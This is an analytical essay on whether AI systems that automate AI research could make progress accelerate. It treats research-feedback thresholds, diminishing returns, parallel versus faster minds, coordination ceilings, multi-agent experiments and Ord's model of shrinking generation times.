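The actual gain appears to be smaller, though the evidence is thin. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

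Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are bad at judging their own productivity, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Human labor is also only one input to AI research, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort.

Two other uncertainties, however, could mean that the gain is above the threshold. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gains may have come mostly at the end. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% a point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold gain. If the tenfold estimate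 is right and research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough.

The calculation therefore makes it look unlikely that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but doesn't rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues roughly agree, and expect the effect of each extra point to keep rising. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported evidence of AI's growing role in research, though both were describing their own products. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

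The estimate is compatible with Forethought's more optimistic one because they describe different situations. In a fully automated loop, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of researchers. At 9% a point, doubling the efficiency of today's software adds only about 48% to research effort, because people still do much of the work and experiments still need chips. With r at 1, that is too little for progress to accelerate. As AI takes over more of the research, the 48% should move towards 100%, and whether progress accelerates would then depend on r. The two estimates aren't fully independent. Davidson wrote or co-wrote both the Forethought estimates and the network model, and Basil Halperin worked on the network model and on this calculation.

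### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop requires AI to be good at improving AI, but not at other work such as managing a hospital, fixing a roof or selling insurance. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The condition for acceleration includes only the narrow capabilities. If their feedback is strong enough, AI research can keep accelerating while the economy changes little.

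Whether economic growth also accelerates depends on how much each software gain improves AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy, and on whether that improvement shrinks with each gain. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency makes AI 10% more useful there, the next doubling 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. AI's usefulness then never rises by more than about 21% in total, even if its software becomes a million times more efficient. If every doubling instead added 10%, faster and faster doublings would eventually speed up economic growth too.

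Such a split could come from how AI systems learn. Software research often produces results quickly and makes them easy to judge, since a program either runs faster or doesn't. The same is true of many problems in mathematics and coding. In most jobs, results take longer to appear and are harder to judge, and the data to learn from may not exist. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Mathematics and parts of chemistry might then advance rapidly while messier fields make little progress.

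But narrow gains could become broad ones. An AI system trying only to score better on benchmarks might discover a way for machines to learn from very few examples. With that method, AI could learn ordinary jobs quickly.

Acceleration can also be limited to some parts of AI research. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, half for steps that AI is good at improving and half for steps it can't yet improve. If AI cut the cost of the first half tenfold, the total would fall to $55 million. Another tenfold cut would bring it only to $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other half. Some improvements also have a hard limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

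If AI capability accelerated only in a narrow field, such as AI research, faster thinking would not by itself speed up economic growth. A company could have AI researchers that thought a hundred times faster than people and cost almost nothing while the economy still grew at 3% a year, because fast, cheap minds raise output only when they can do the work that produces it.

### The objection from diminishing returns

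The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that research can sustain this kind of growth, because he argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares finding them to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad sees no reason why AI research should be different, and thinks that anyone who predicts a long acceleration needs exceptionally strong evidence.

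When AI improves its own software, its capability can grow faster and faster even as ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows fast enough to make up for the added difficulty. In both of our examples β is 0.5, so ideas get harder to find at the same rate, but growth speeds up in one and slows down in the other.

The density of chips, which Thorstad uses as a leading example, doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only a little over four times. If the number of chip researchers had doubled each time density did, it would have grown about a millionfold, far more than the actual increase in research effort. The figures for drugs and crops show research becoming less productive, but we can't tell from them whether a workforce that grew with each success could have offset the decline.

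This answers the claim that diminishing returns must prevent acceleration, but Thorstad also doubts that the acceleration could last. He argues against the hypothesis that machines will keep improving until they exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. For the loop to accelerate that far, r would have to stay above 1 through many doublings, and past data can't show that it would. Burtsev finds that, within any one approach to AI, acceleration must end if the remaining improvements become hard enough to find.

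The acceleration might end quite early. In the example with r at 1.2, if β rises by 0.02 after each doubling, the doubling time falls from 3 months to 2.4 by the sixth doubling, about 16 months in, and then starts to lengthen. Software would be 64 times as efficient by then, but it would never have improved more than a quarter faster than at the start.

Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. But Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit lies just above human ability. Human intelligence varies widely, and people were merely the first animals clever enough to do science. The first AI systems able to take over AI research will also probably need far more computing to train than a brain performs while a child grows up, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist. These are good reasons to expect room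 for improvement, but they don't show that improvements will come fast enough to keep r above 1.

Economic growth requires much less than the hypothesis that Thorstad rejects. He treats the weaker economic claims as a separate matter and says that they are contentious but deserve serious consideration. A tenfold fall in the cost of machine workers, from Case A to Case B, was enough to turn a shrinking machine economy into a growing one. Even a loop with r at 0.8 could cut the cost that much within a year if the savings applied to ordinary work as well as to AI research.

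## Whether many slow minds can replace fewer fast ones

The research equation, like most growth models, depends on total researcher-years, regardless of whether people work them at once or in sequence. So far we have assumed that Case C's faster thinking doubles the pace of research. To replace that guess, we need to know how much people lose by working in parallel instead of in sequence.

Besides duplicating one another's work, which λ measures, they have to wait, because some steps can't begin until earlier ones have finished.

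Suppose a field has 100 directions worth exploring, each of which takes one researcher a month, and the results determine which 100 to explore next. One researcher needs 100 months for each round, while a hundred who divide the list need one month. A thousand also need one month, because 900 of them have nothing new to do. But if the hundred researchers and their experiments all run ten times faster, a round takes about three days. These times assume that the researchers divide the list without overlap. If each of the hundred picks a direction at random, they cover only about 63 of the 100 in the first month.

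### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described how sequential steps limit the gain from extra workers. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If a project would take one mind ten years, including one year of steps that must be done in order, a thousand human-speed minds could finish it in just over a year, or 9.9 times faster. Even a million couldn't make it ten times faster, because the sequential steps would still take a year. A hundred minds at ten times human speed supply the same total labor as the thousand, but they would finish the sequential steps in about five weeks and the whole project in 40 days, which is 92 times faster than one human-speed mind.

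*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares Amdahl's law with two other rules. John Gustafson replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people often use extra processors to take on bigger problems rather than to finish the same problem sooner. In our example, a thousand slow minds working on separate projects could complete a thousand of them in ten years, and so could a hundred fast minds. Faster minds have an advantage when later projects need the results of earlier ones. Amdahl's formula leaves out the burden of communication, which, according to Fred Brooks's rule from software engineering, grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost half a million.

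The same formula describes work that machines can't speed up at all. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that making 40% of scientific work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by only about 65%. The limit is looser if other work can partly substitute for the slow part. A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) implies that unlimited computing would raise research capacity up to 100-fold if people must still do a tenth of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, compared with tenfold under Amdahl's law. Such limits apply to both numerous minds and fast minds, so they don't favor either.

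### Equal work at different speeds

With λ at 0.4, a hundred researchers make 100^0.4, or 6.3, times as much progress in a year as one researcher. If they think ten times faster, and everything they wait for also runs ten times faster, they fit ten such years into one and make 63 times as much progress. All four teams below do a thousand researcher-years of work a year:

| Team | Progress per year, relative to one human-speed mind |
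|---|---|
| 1,000 minds at human speed | 16 |
| 100 minds at 10× human speed | 63 |
| 10 minds at 100× human speed | 251 |
| 1 mind at 1,000× human speed | 1,000 |

For a fixed amount of work, minds that are s times as fast make s^(1−λ) times as much progress. A tenfold gain in speed therefore multiplies progress by 4 if λ is 0.4 and by 2 if λ is 0.7. If λ is 1, speed makes no difference.

We can now redo the comparison of Cases B and C from the section on ideas, with λ at 0.4 instead of 1 and β at 1.25 to keep λ/β at 0.32. Case C's research is then four times as productive as Case B's. Growth passes 30% a year after about 33 years in Case B and after 12 to 13 years in Case C. Speed therefore brings explosive growth forward by about two decades, compared with six years in the earlier example.

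If the k² rule applied to Case C's speed, the equipment for 100 of its minds would run only about 32. Those 32 would still make 40 times one mind's progress, far more than the thousand slow minds would make. If λ were above two thirds, the slow minds would make more progress.

The assumption about experiments matters more. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that wait. Thinking ten times faster then speeds up the whole process only 1.8-fold. A hundred fast minds would make about 11 times as much progress as one slow mind, compared with 16 times for a thousand slow minds.

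Speed that keeps rising might make growth accelerate where it otherwise wouldn't, though a single gain in speed can't. In one of our examples of AI improving its own software, λ was 0.4 and β was 0.5, so each doubling of efficiency took 7% longer than the last. That assumed every gain in efficiency went into running more AI researchers. If every gain went into making the same researchers faster, nothing would be lost to duplication, and each doubling would take 29% less time than the one before. Progress would also accelerate with a mixture of the two, if researchers got more than 12% faster with each doubling of efficiency and the rest of the gain went into running more of them. But experiments would also have to keep getting faster on the same chips, and delays between chips limit how fast any mind can run, so this is more a mathematical possibility than a forecast.

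### The case for time over numbers

All of this depends on λ, which nobody has measured well. Comparing the growth of technology with the growth of research effort, as Bloom and colleagues did, gives only the ratio λ/β, so low values of both fit the data as well as high values. If both are low, researchers are getting in one another's way. If both are high, new ideas are getting harder to find. Fast minds would help a great deal with crowding among researchers but not with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

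Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that people get in one another's way, or at least that extra time is worth much more than extra people. In his view, our century differs from the eleventh mostly because of a long series of discoveries that had to come one after another, a property he called "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, for example. It also seemed to him that science had changed the world no faster between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite vastly more scientists. And Intel had never hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggested that the company's best future discoveries depended on ones it hadn't yet made.

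Neither observation is decisive. Yudkowsky admitted that he knew most fields only from a distance, and his description of science fits a high β as well as a low λ. Shulman pointed out that Intel might have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Yudkowsky mostly blamed scientific bureaucracy for the small gains from adding scientists, and bureaucracy would not necessarily hold back a group of machines.

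Yudkowsky's example from chess has a similar weakness. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played an internet game against a World Team. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Most of the voters were much weaker players than he was, and unlike machines, they couldn't copy the skill of their strongest teammates. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions.

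He was more persuasive on how often researchers wait for equipment. Most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that brains limit the work more than instruments do. Astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would not get them more observations.

Yet Yudkowsky did not expect faster hardware to drive an intelligence explosion. Processors had gained little serial speed since 2004, and he thought AI would benefit more from better algorithms and from spreading onto more machines. He expected the first advanced systems to take far more steps than necessary to reach a conclusion. Better algorithms could make the same mind much faster by removing many of those steps.

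Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) names the two alternatives. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds and does best on problems that divide easily into parts. Bostrom thought either kind could eventually build the other. If so, the slow minds of Case B might invent the fast ones of Case C, and the acceleration would not need fast minds to start.

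### Trammell's ceiling

Even a low λ may overstate how much adding researchers speeds up research. With λ at 0.4, research can go 100 times faster if 100,000 times as many people do it, and a large enough team could reach any pace. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. His accompanying paper is *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

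Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double it in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that organises AI agents into teams is another example. At any moment, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

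This gives three possible outcomes once AI does all the research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual condition for an explosion applies.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

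Suppose that in our equation for the software loop, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months. The whole series of doublings then ends after 45 months, provided the number of AI researchers a project can use at once doubles each time software does. If the project already has the most researchers it can use, and that limit rises by only 87% with each doubling, the series takes about nine years. If the limit rises by 78%, every doubling takes three months and growth is only exponential. If it rises by less, each doubling takes longer than the last. So a fairly small shortfall in coordination could prevent an explosion when r is only slightly above 1.

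Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the ceiling. If he's right, we can learn little from historical data about where the ceiling is. Estimates of r remain useful because r below 1 rules out an explosion on a fixed set of chips in his model too, although r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

The ceiling applies only to new ideas, so an economy can go on accumulating machine workers as before.

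AI research is limited by the serial depth of its experiments and by how well researchers coordinate their thinking. A training run contains calculations that need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten each run. Researchers also can't run every possible experiment at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another and combine what they find.

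Faster minds make coordination easier because a project needs fewer of them to do the same amount of thinking. They don't shorten a training run. That would require faster chips or algorithms with fewer sequential steps.

### Slow corporations

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who both study the risks of advanced AI, take a more optimistic view of what speed and number can do together. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that each use ten million chip-years of computing:

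| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the world's best | All on a level with the world's 100 best |

Greenblatt compares three hypothetical companies. NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has less speed, staff and talent. AutomatedCorp is NormalCorp with 200,000 AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as people. A factor of about three comes from working around the clock, so their serial speed is less than 50 times that of people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match a week of SlowCorp's progress in at most about a tenth of a year. He argues that if losing that much speed, staff and talent makes a company ten times slower, gaining at least as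 much should make it about ten times faster or more, and his best guess is 20 times.

He allows for duplication by supposing that λ is 0.7 when a company grows from 800 researchers to 4,000, but only 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. With those values, AutomatedCorp's extra staff make research only 3.2 times faster. If its speed counted in full, that would multiply the gain by 50, to about 160. The guess of 20 is far lower, mainly because AutomatedCorp has no more computing power for experiments than NormalCorp.

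The argument depends on symmetry, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several ways it could fail. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its wheat, but a farm with a hundred times as much water would gain little. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is like this, because the computing it uses has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and researchers still make good use of it. One commenter answered that the scarce input might be experiments near the largest scale of the day, and the number of those hadn't grown in the same way. Another objected that much of SlowCorp's handicap would come from being unprepared, because it would have 625,000 chips for every researcher in a world whose methods had developed around far fewer. I find this last objection convincing, and it means we can learn less about AutomatedCorp from imagining SlowCorp struggling for a week than it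 seems.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Several teams have tried this with a few agents, but nobody has yet done it with thousands.

The most informative test comes from Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, a study led by researchers at Meta. They gave one, two, four or eight agents the task of building machine-learning models for 30 past competitions. Each agent had its own chip, and all of them could build on the best solutions found so far. The scores below are average percentile ranks among the competition entries, so 60 means better than about 60% of them:

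| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

One agent working for 24 hours uses as much computing as eight agents working for three hours. It also does as much as one agent would do in three hours if the agent and its experiments ran eight times as fast. The single agent scored 56.8 and the eight agents 59.9, each with a margin of error of nearly four points, so eight slow agents appear to have done about as well as one fast one. With λ at 0.4, the fast agent should have made 3.5 times as much progress as the eight slow ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a lone agent tends to get stuck improving one mediocre idea, while a group pursues several.

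The other rows are less encouraging for large numbers of agents. Going from four agents to eight gained almost nothing after the first few hours. Eight agents that couldn't see one another's results levelled off close to where the single agent ended up, so most of the lasting benefit came from sharing. In the formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results, the best number of agents grows with the square root of the computing budget. If the budget grew 100-fold, the best use of it would be to run ten times as many agents for ten times as long. A company that couldn't wait that long would need faster agents and faster experiments. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that the result is specific to their system.

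Tasks differ greatly in how well they divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 set-ups, keeping total computing the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent, because dividing the fixed computing budget left each member too little for reasoning. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The tasks were mostly office, coding and web tasks rather than research, but the planning result is what we would expect from Amdahl's law.

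Teams can also become too large. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance on exam-style questions rose and then fell as agents were added. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, as Brooks's rule would imply if every agent read every other agent's messages.

Two other experiments fit the optimistic view better. *AutoScientists* (2026) comes close to what Trammell proposes, since its agents used five-minute experiments to try to improve the training of a small language model. They formed three teams and found seven improvements in largely unrelated parts of the program, which suggests that separate researchers could have found many of them at the same time. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled a robot and copied successful methods from the others. Adding more agents and robots greatly reduced the time they needed to find a reliable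 way to do a task. Physical experiments can thus also run in parallel, given enough money for robots.

Putting the results together may be harder than producing them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev, 2026) describes giving swarms of coding agents broad research topics and telling them not to stop. Within weeks they had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of theory. Gusev's team estimates that a full review would take months. Until someone does that review, the volume of output doesn't measure progress. Machines could also do the reviewing, but they would need to be reliable, and each reviewer adds more work to coordinate.

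### Easier coordination and better minds

Estimates of λ from human research may be too low for machines. Extra human researchers achieve less partly because a growing field has to hire less talented people and spend years training them, whereas a copy of an AI researcher is immediately as good as the original. Trammell accepts that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical weights and the same context, and can share code and experiment logs without any training. He expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers a project can use, but a fast-growing population of AI researchers could still reach the new limit.

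Identical copies tend to think of the same ideas. In our field with 100 directions, a shared list would stop two copies from choosing the same direction, but it wouldn't help if every copy overlooked the best one. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this sameness a severe limitation of current systems, but thinks developers should eventually be able to remove it by training copies differently.

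Smarter minds could matter more than either faster or more numerous ones. A better researcher chooses better experiments, so the same results need fewer rounds of testing and fewer people to coordinate. Some growth models count one excellent researcher as several ordinary ones. In those models, a limit on the number of copies matters less, because much of the growth in "researchers" comes from better minds, which don't crowd one another. Counting this way assumes, however, that each gain in ability is worth as much as the last.

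The competitions in *AIRA2* allow a rough comparison of all three. Eight agents running on Google's Gemini 3.0 scored 71.8 after 24 hours, and eight running on the next version, Gemini 3.1, scored 71.7 after three. Upgrading the model helped about as much as making the agents and their experiments eight times faster, and far more than doubling the number of agents from four to eight. Some of that gain might come from memorization, because many winning solutions to these competitions are public and the newer model may have seen more of them in training.

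## How long each round of improvement takes

Even a company with all the researchers it can use has to finish an improvement before its AI researchers can benefit from it. The generation time is the calendar time that one round of improvement takes. If AI researchers design a better model, train it and put it to work on the next design, the generation time runs from when one model starts work to when its successor does.

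In some of the oldest models of an intelligence explosion, the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero because the researchers keep getting faster. Minds faster than biological ones matter more in these models than in any others.

### Rounds that keep getting shorter

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the simplest model of an intelligence explosion, which goes back to Solomonoff. In this model, AI researchers do the work that keeps computer speeds doubling, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

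Solomonoff's own version used more researchers instead of faster ones. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

yearly increase in c = R × x

yearly growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

where R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists. The 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community doesn't grow, as Solomonoff thought it did in 1985. When artificial scientists are as numerous as human ones, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years. If R is 1, each year's spending would buy a second community at the starting price, and the equations reach infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth over 21. Solomonoff thought the middle case realistic, and expected the community to grow at least 100-fold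 in those 11 years.

Solomonoff's equations assume that doubling the number of researchers always halves the time needed to produce the next improvement. In Ord's version, researchers who think twice as fast would also halve that time, without having to divide up the work. Both versions leave out any time spent waiting for a factory to make the new chips.

Moravec calculated how weak the feedback between computers and knowledge could be and still produce infinite growth by a finite date. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their total power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the number of computers and the power of each both grow in proportion to knowledge, total power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec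 (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 is enough, though the date may be remote. For example, if capability starts out growing at 10% a year and its yearly increase is proportional to its square, it becomes infinite after ten years. With an exponent of 1.1 it takes 100 years, and with 1.01 it takes 1,000.

Ord restates the threshold for separate generations of machines. If the first generation takes 24 months to produce its successor, and each later one takes less time in proportion to its speed, the rounds take this many months:

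| Round | Speed doubles every round | Round n is n² times as fast | Round n is n times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| All rounds together | 48 months | 39 months | no limit |

In the last column, the rounds shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total length to be finite. The first hundred take about ten years and the first million about 29 years. If speed grew only slightly faster than in that column, the total would be finite.

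### Ord's theorem

Our research equation leaves out the time it takes to develop each generation of AI. When AI software becomes 1% more efficient, we assume that 1% more research work is available immediately. In reality, improvements arrive in steps, because a model can't do the research for its successor until it has been trained.

Ord compares repeated rounds of improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People barely notice the steps, and a continuous equation describes the noise well enough. The steps are harder to ignore when each round of improvement takes months or years.

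Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- Capability would eventually pass every level if the rounds went on for ever.

If the lengths of successive rounds of improvement add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the lengths add up to a finite time, infinitely many rounds finish within that time, and capability passes every level unless something caps it.

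Bigger gains per round can't make up for rounds of fixed length. Suppose every round takes three months, and each one squares capability, starting from 2:

| Time | Capability | Average doubling time in the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 3 months |
| 6 months | 16 | 6 weeks |
| 9 months | 256 | 3 weeks |
| 12 months | 65,536 | 11 days |
| 24 months | about 10^77 | 17 hours |

This growth is super-exponential, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet capability is finite at every date. Gains that get smaller every round can still make capability infinite by a finite date if the rounds shorten fast enough. For example, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually add up to more than any given level.

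Many growth models obscure the difference between super-exponential growth and a singularity. In a continuous equation where the increase in capability depends on a power of capability, all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity. Ord, like Moravec before him, shows that other continuous equations allow super-exponential growth without a singularity, but only in a narrow range of cases. When improvement happens in separate rounds, super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal result.

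A rising growth rate therefore isn't a sign that capability will become infinite at some date. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year and still be finite at every later date. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't settle the matter, because both conditions depend on what happens in every later round.

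### What a fixed delay does to the software loop

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements as separate events that arrive at random, and more often as capability grows. In line with Ord's theorem, capability can still reach infinity through separate steps if the waits between them shrink fast enough. In this model, that happens whenever r, the return to research, is above 1.

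Larger steps do make the date harder to predict. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months and an r of about 1.39, a central estimate from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If each improvement adds 1% to capability, the model has a 90% chance of reaching infinity between months 15 and 18. If each improvement doubles capability, the range widens to months 10 to 32. Li and colleagues don't offer either range as a forecast.

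They then add a fixed delay between finding an improvement and having AI researchers who use it. Improvements can still arrive continuously, as they would at a company that staggered its training runs. But if each one takes at least the same minimum time to reach the researchers, capability never becomes infinite in finite time, whatever the value of r.

We can apply their equation to the software loop from earlier, with λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and r therefore at 1.2. Without a delay, the first doubling took three months and the series ended after about 45. The second column below adds a three-month delay, starting at the same pace with software that had not been improving beforehand:

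| Time | Gain in software efficiency, no delay | With a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 23-fold | 9-fold |
| 24 months | 2,100-fold | 130-fold |
| 36 months | 12-million-fold | 3,100-fold |
| 45 months | infinite | 57,000-fold |

Progress still accelerates with the delay. Efficiency doubles about every four months early on and about every two months by month 45. Whether progress accelerates therefore still depends on whether r is above 1, and the delay affects how quickly it accelerates. A forecast that leaves out a three-month delay can be wrong by a factor of thousands within three years.

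The result depends on every improvement going through the delay. Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover a loop that also has an instant route for improvements. If the instant improvements could sustain acceleration on their own, singular growth would be possible again.

Burtsev finds a related limit on how fast feedback can amplify a gain. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to 1.5 further units one development cycle later, and a cycle takes six months. An extra gain today then can't grow more than about 1.5-fold every six months, however much research a company does per month. More researchers and chips bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it.

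### When rounds reach a minimum length

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Once they stop shrinking, improving by a fixed amount each round gives linear growth, and improving by a fixed percentage gives exponential growth, which Ord finds quite plausible.

Take the doublings of the first example again, at 24 months, 12, 6 and 3. These four rounds take 45 months. If three months is the shortest possible round, capability then doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold growth. Other minimum lengths give very different rates:

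| Shortest possible round | End of the first round of that length | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | month 36 | 2-fold |
| 6 months | month 42 | 4-fold |
| 3 months | month 45 | 16-fold |
| 6 weeks | month 46.5 | 256-fold |
| None | – | infinite at month 48 |

At the start, capability doubled every 24 months, which is growth of 41% a year. If the doubling time can fall no lower than six months, growth still rises to 300% a year. A few reductions in the length of the loop are therefore enough to raise the growth rate greatly, but growth becomes infinite in finite time only if loops keep getting faster without limit.

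Ord describes a possible explosion in four phases. In the first, human researchers drive exponential growth. In the second, AI takes over more of the work, rounds shorten towards machine speeds and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. In the third, rounds can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate. In the fourth, capability levels off as it nears some ceiling. In our example where rounds take at least three months, the second phase takes less than four years and the third begins with 16-fold growth a year.

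The ceiling need not be near the limits of intelligence. Progress could stall at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or for lack of training data on some subjects. Ord also considers other patterns of gains per round, so the four phases are a plausible sequence, not a prediction. But a lower ceiling or a longer minimum round doesn't necessarily make the process slow. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

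### Which rounds faster thinking would shorten

How long a round of AI improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that an AI system could take seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest chips, could take decades.

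Faster minds would shorten some of these loops much more than others:

- **Scaffolds.** Nearly all of the time goes on the model's own thinking, so a model that ran ten times faster would get through a round almost ten times sooner.
- **Pretraining.** Researchers who thought faster would plan a run and interpret its results sooner, but the run itself would take as long as before. Li and colleagues put training runs at months.
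- **Post-training.** In this later stage, a model practises on tasks, many of which have answers that a program can check. Much of the time can go on the model's own attempts, so a faster model could shorten the training itself, unless the attempts involve long waits for other programs.
- **Chip design.** Faster engineers would finish a design sooner. The factory would still need time to make the chips, and the engineers would need working chips to find some of their mistakes.
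- **New factories.** Planning would speed up, but the months or years of construction mostly wouldn't.

These figures are rough, and the generation times inside leading AI companies matter most. Ord suggests that requiring those companies to report theirs may be good policy, especially for pretraining and for post-training on checkable tasks.

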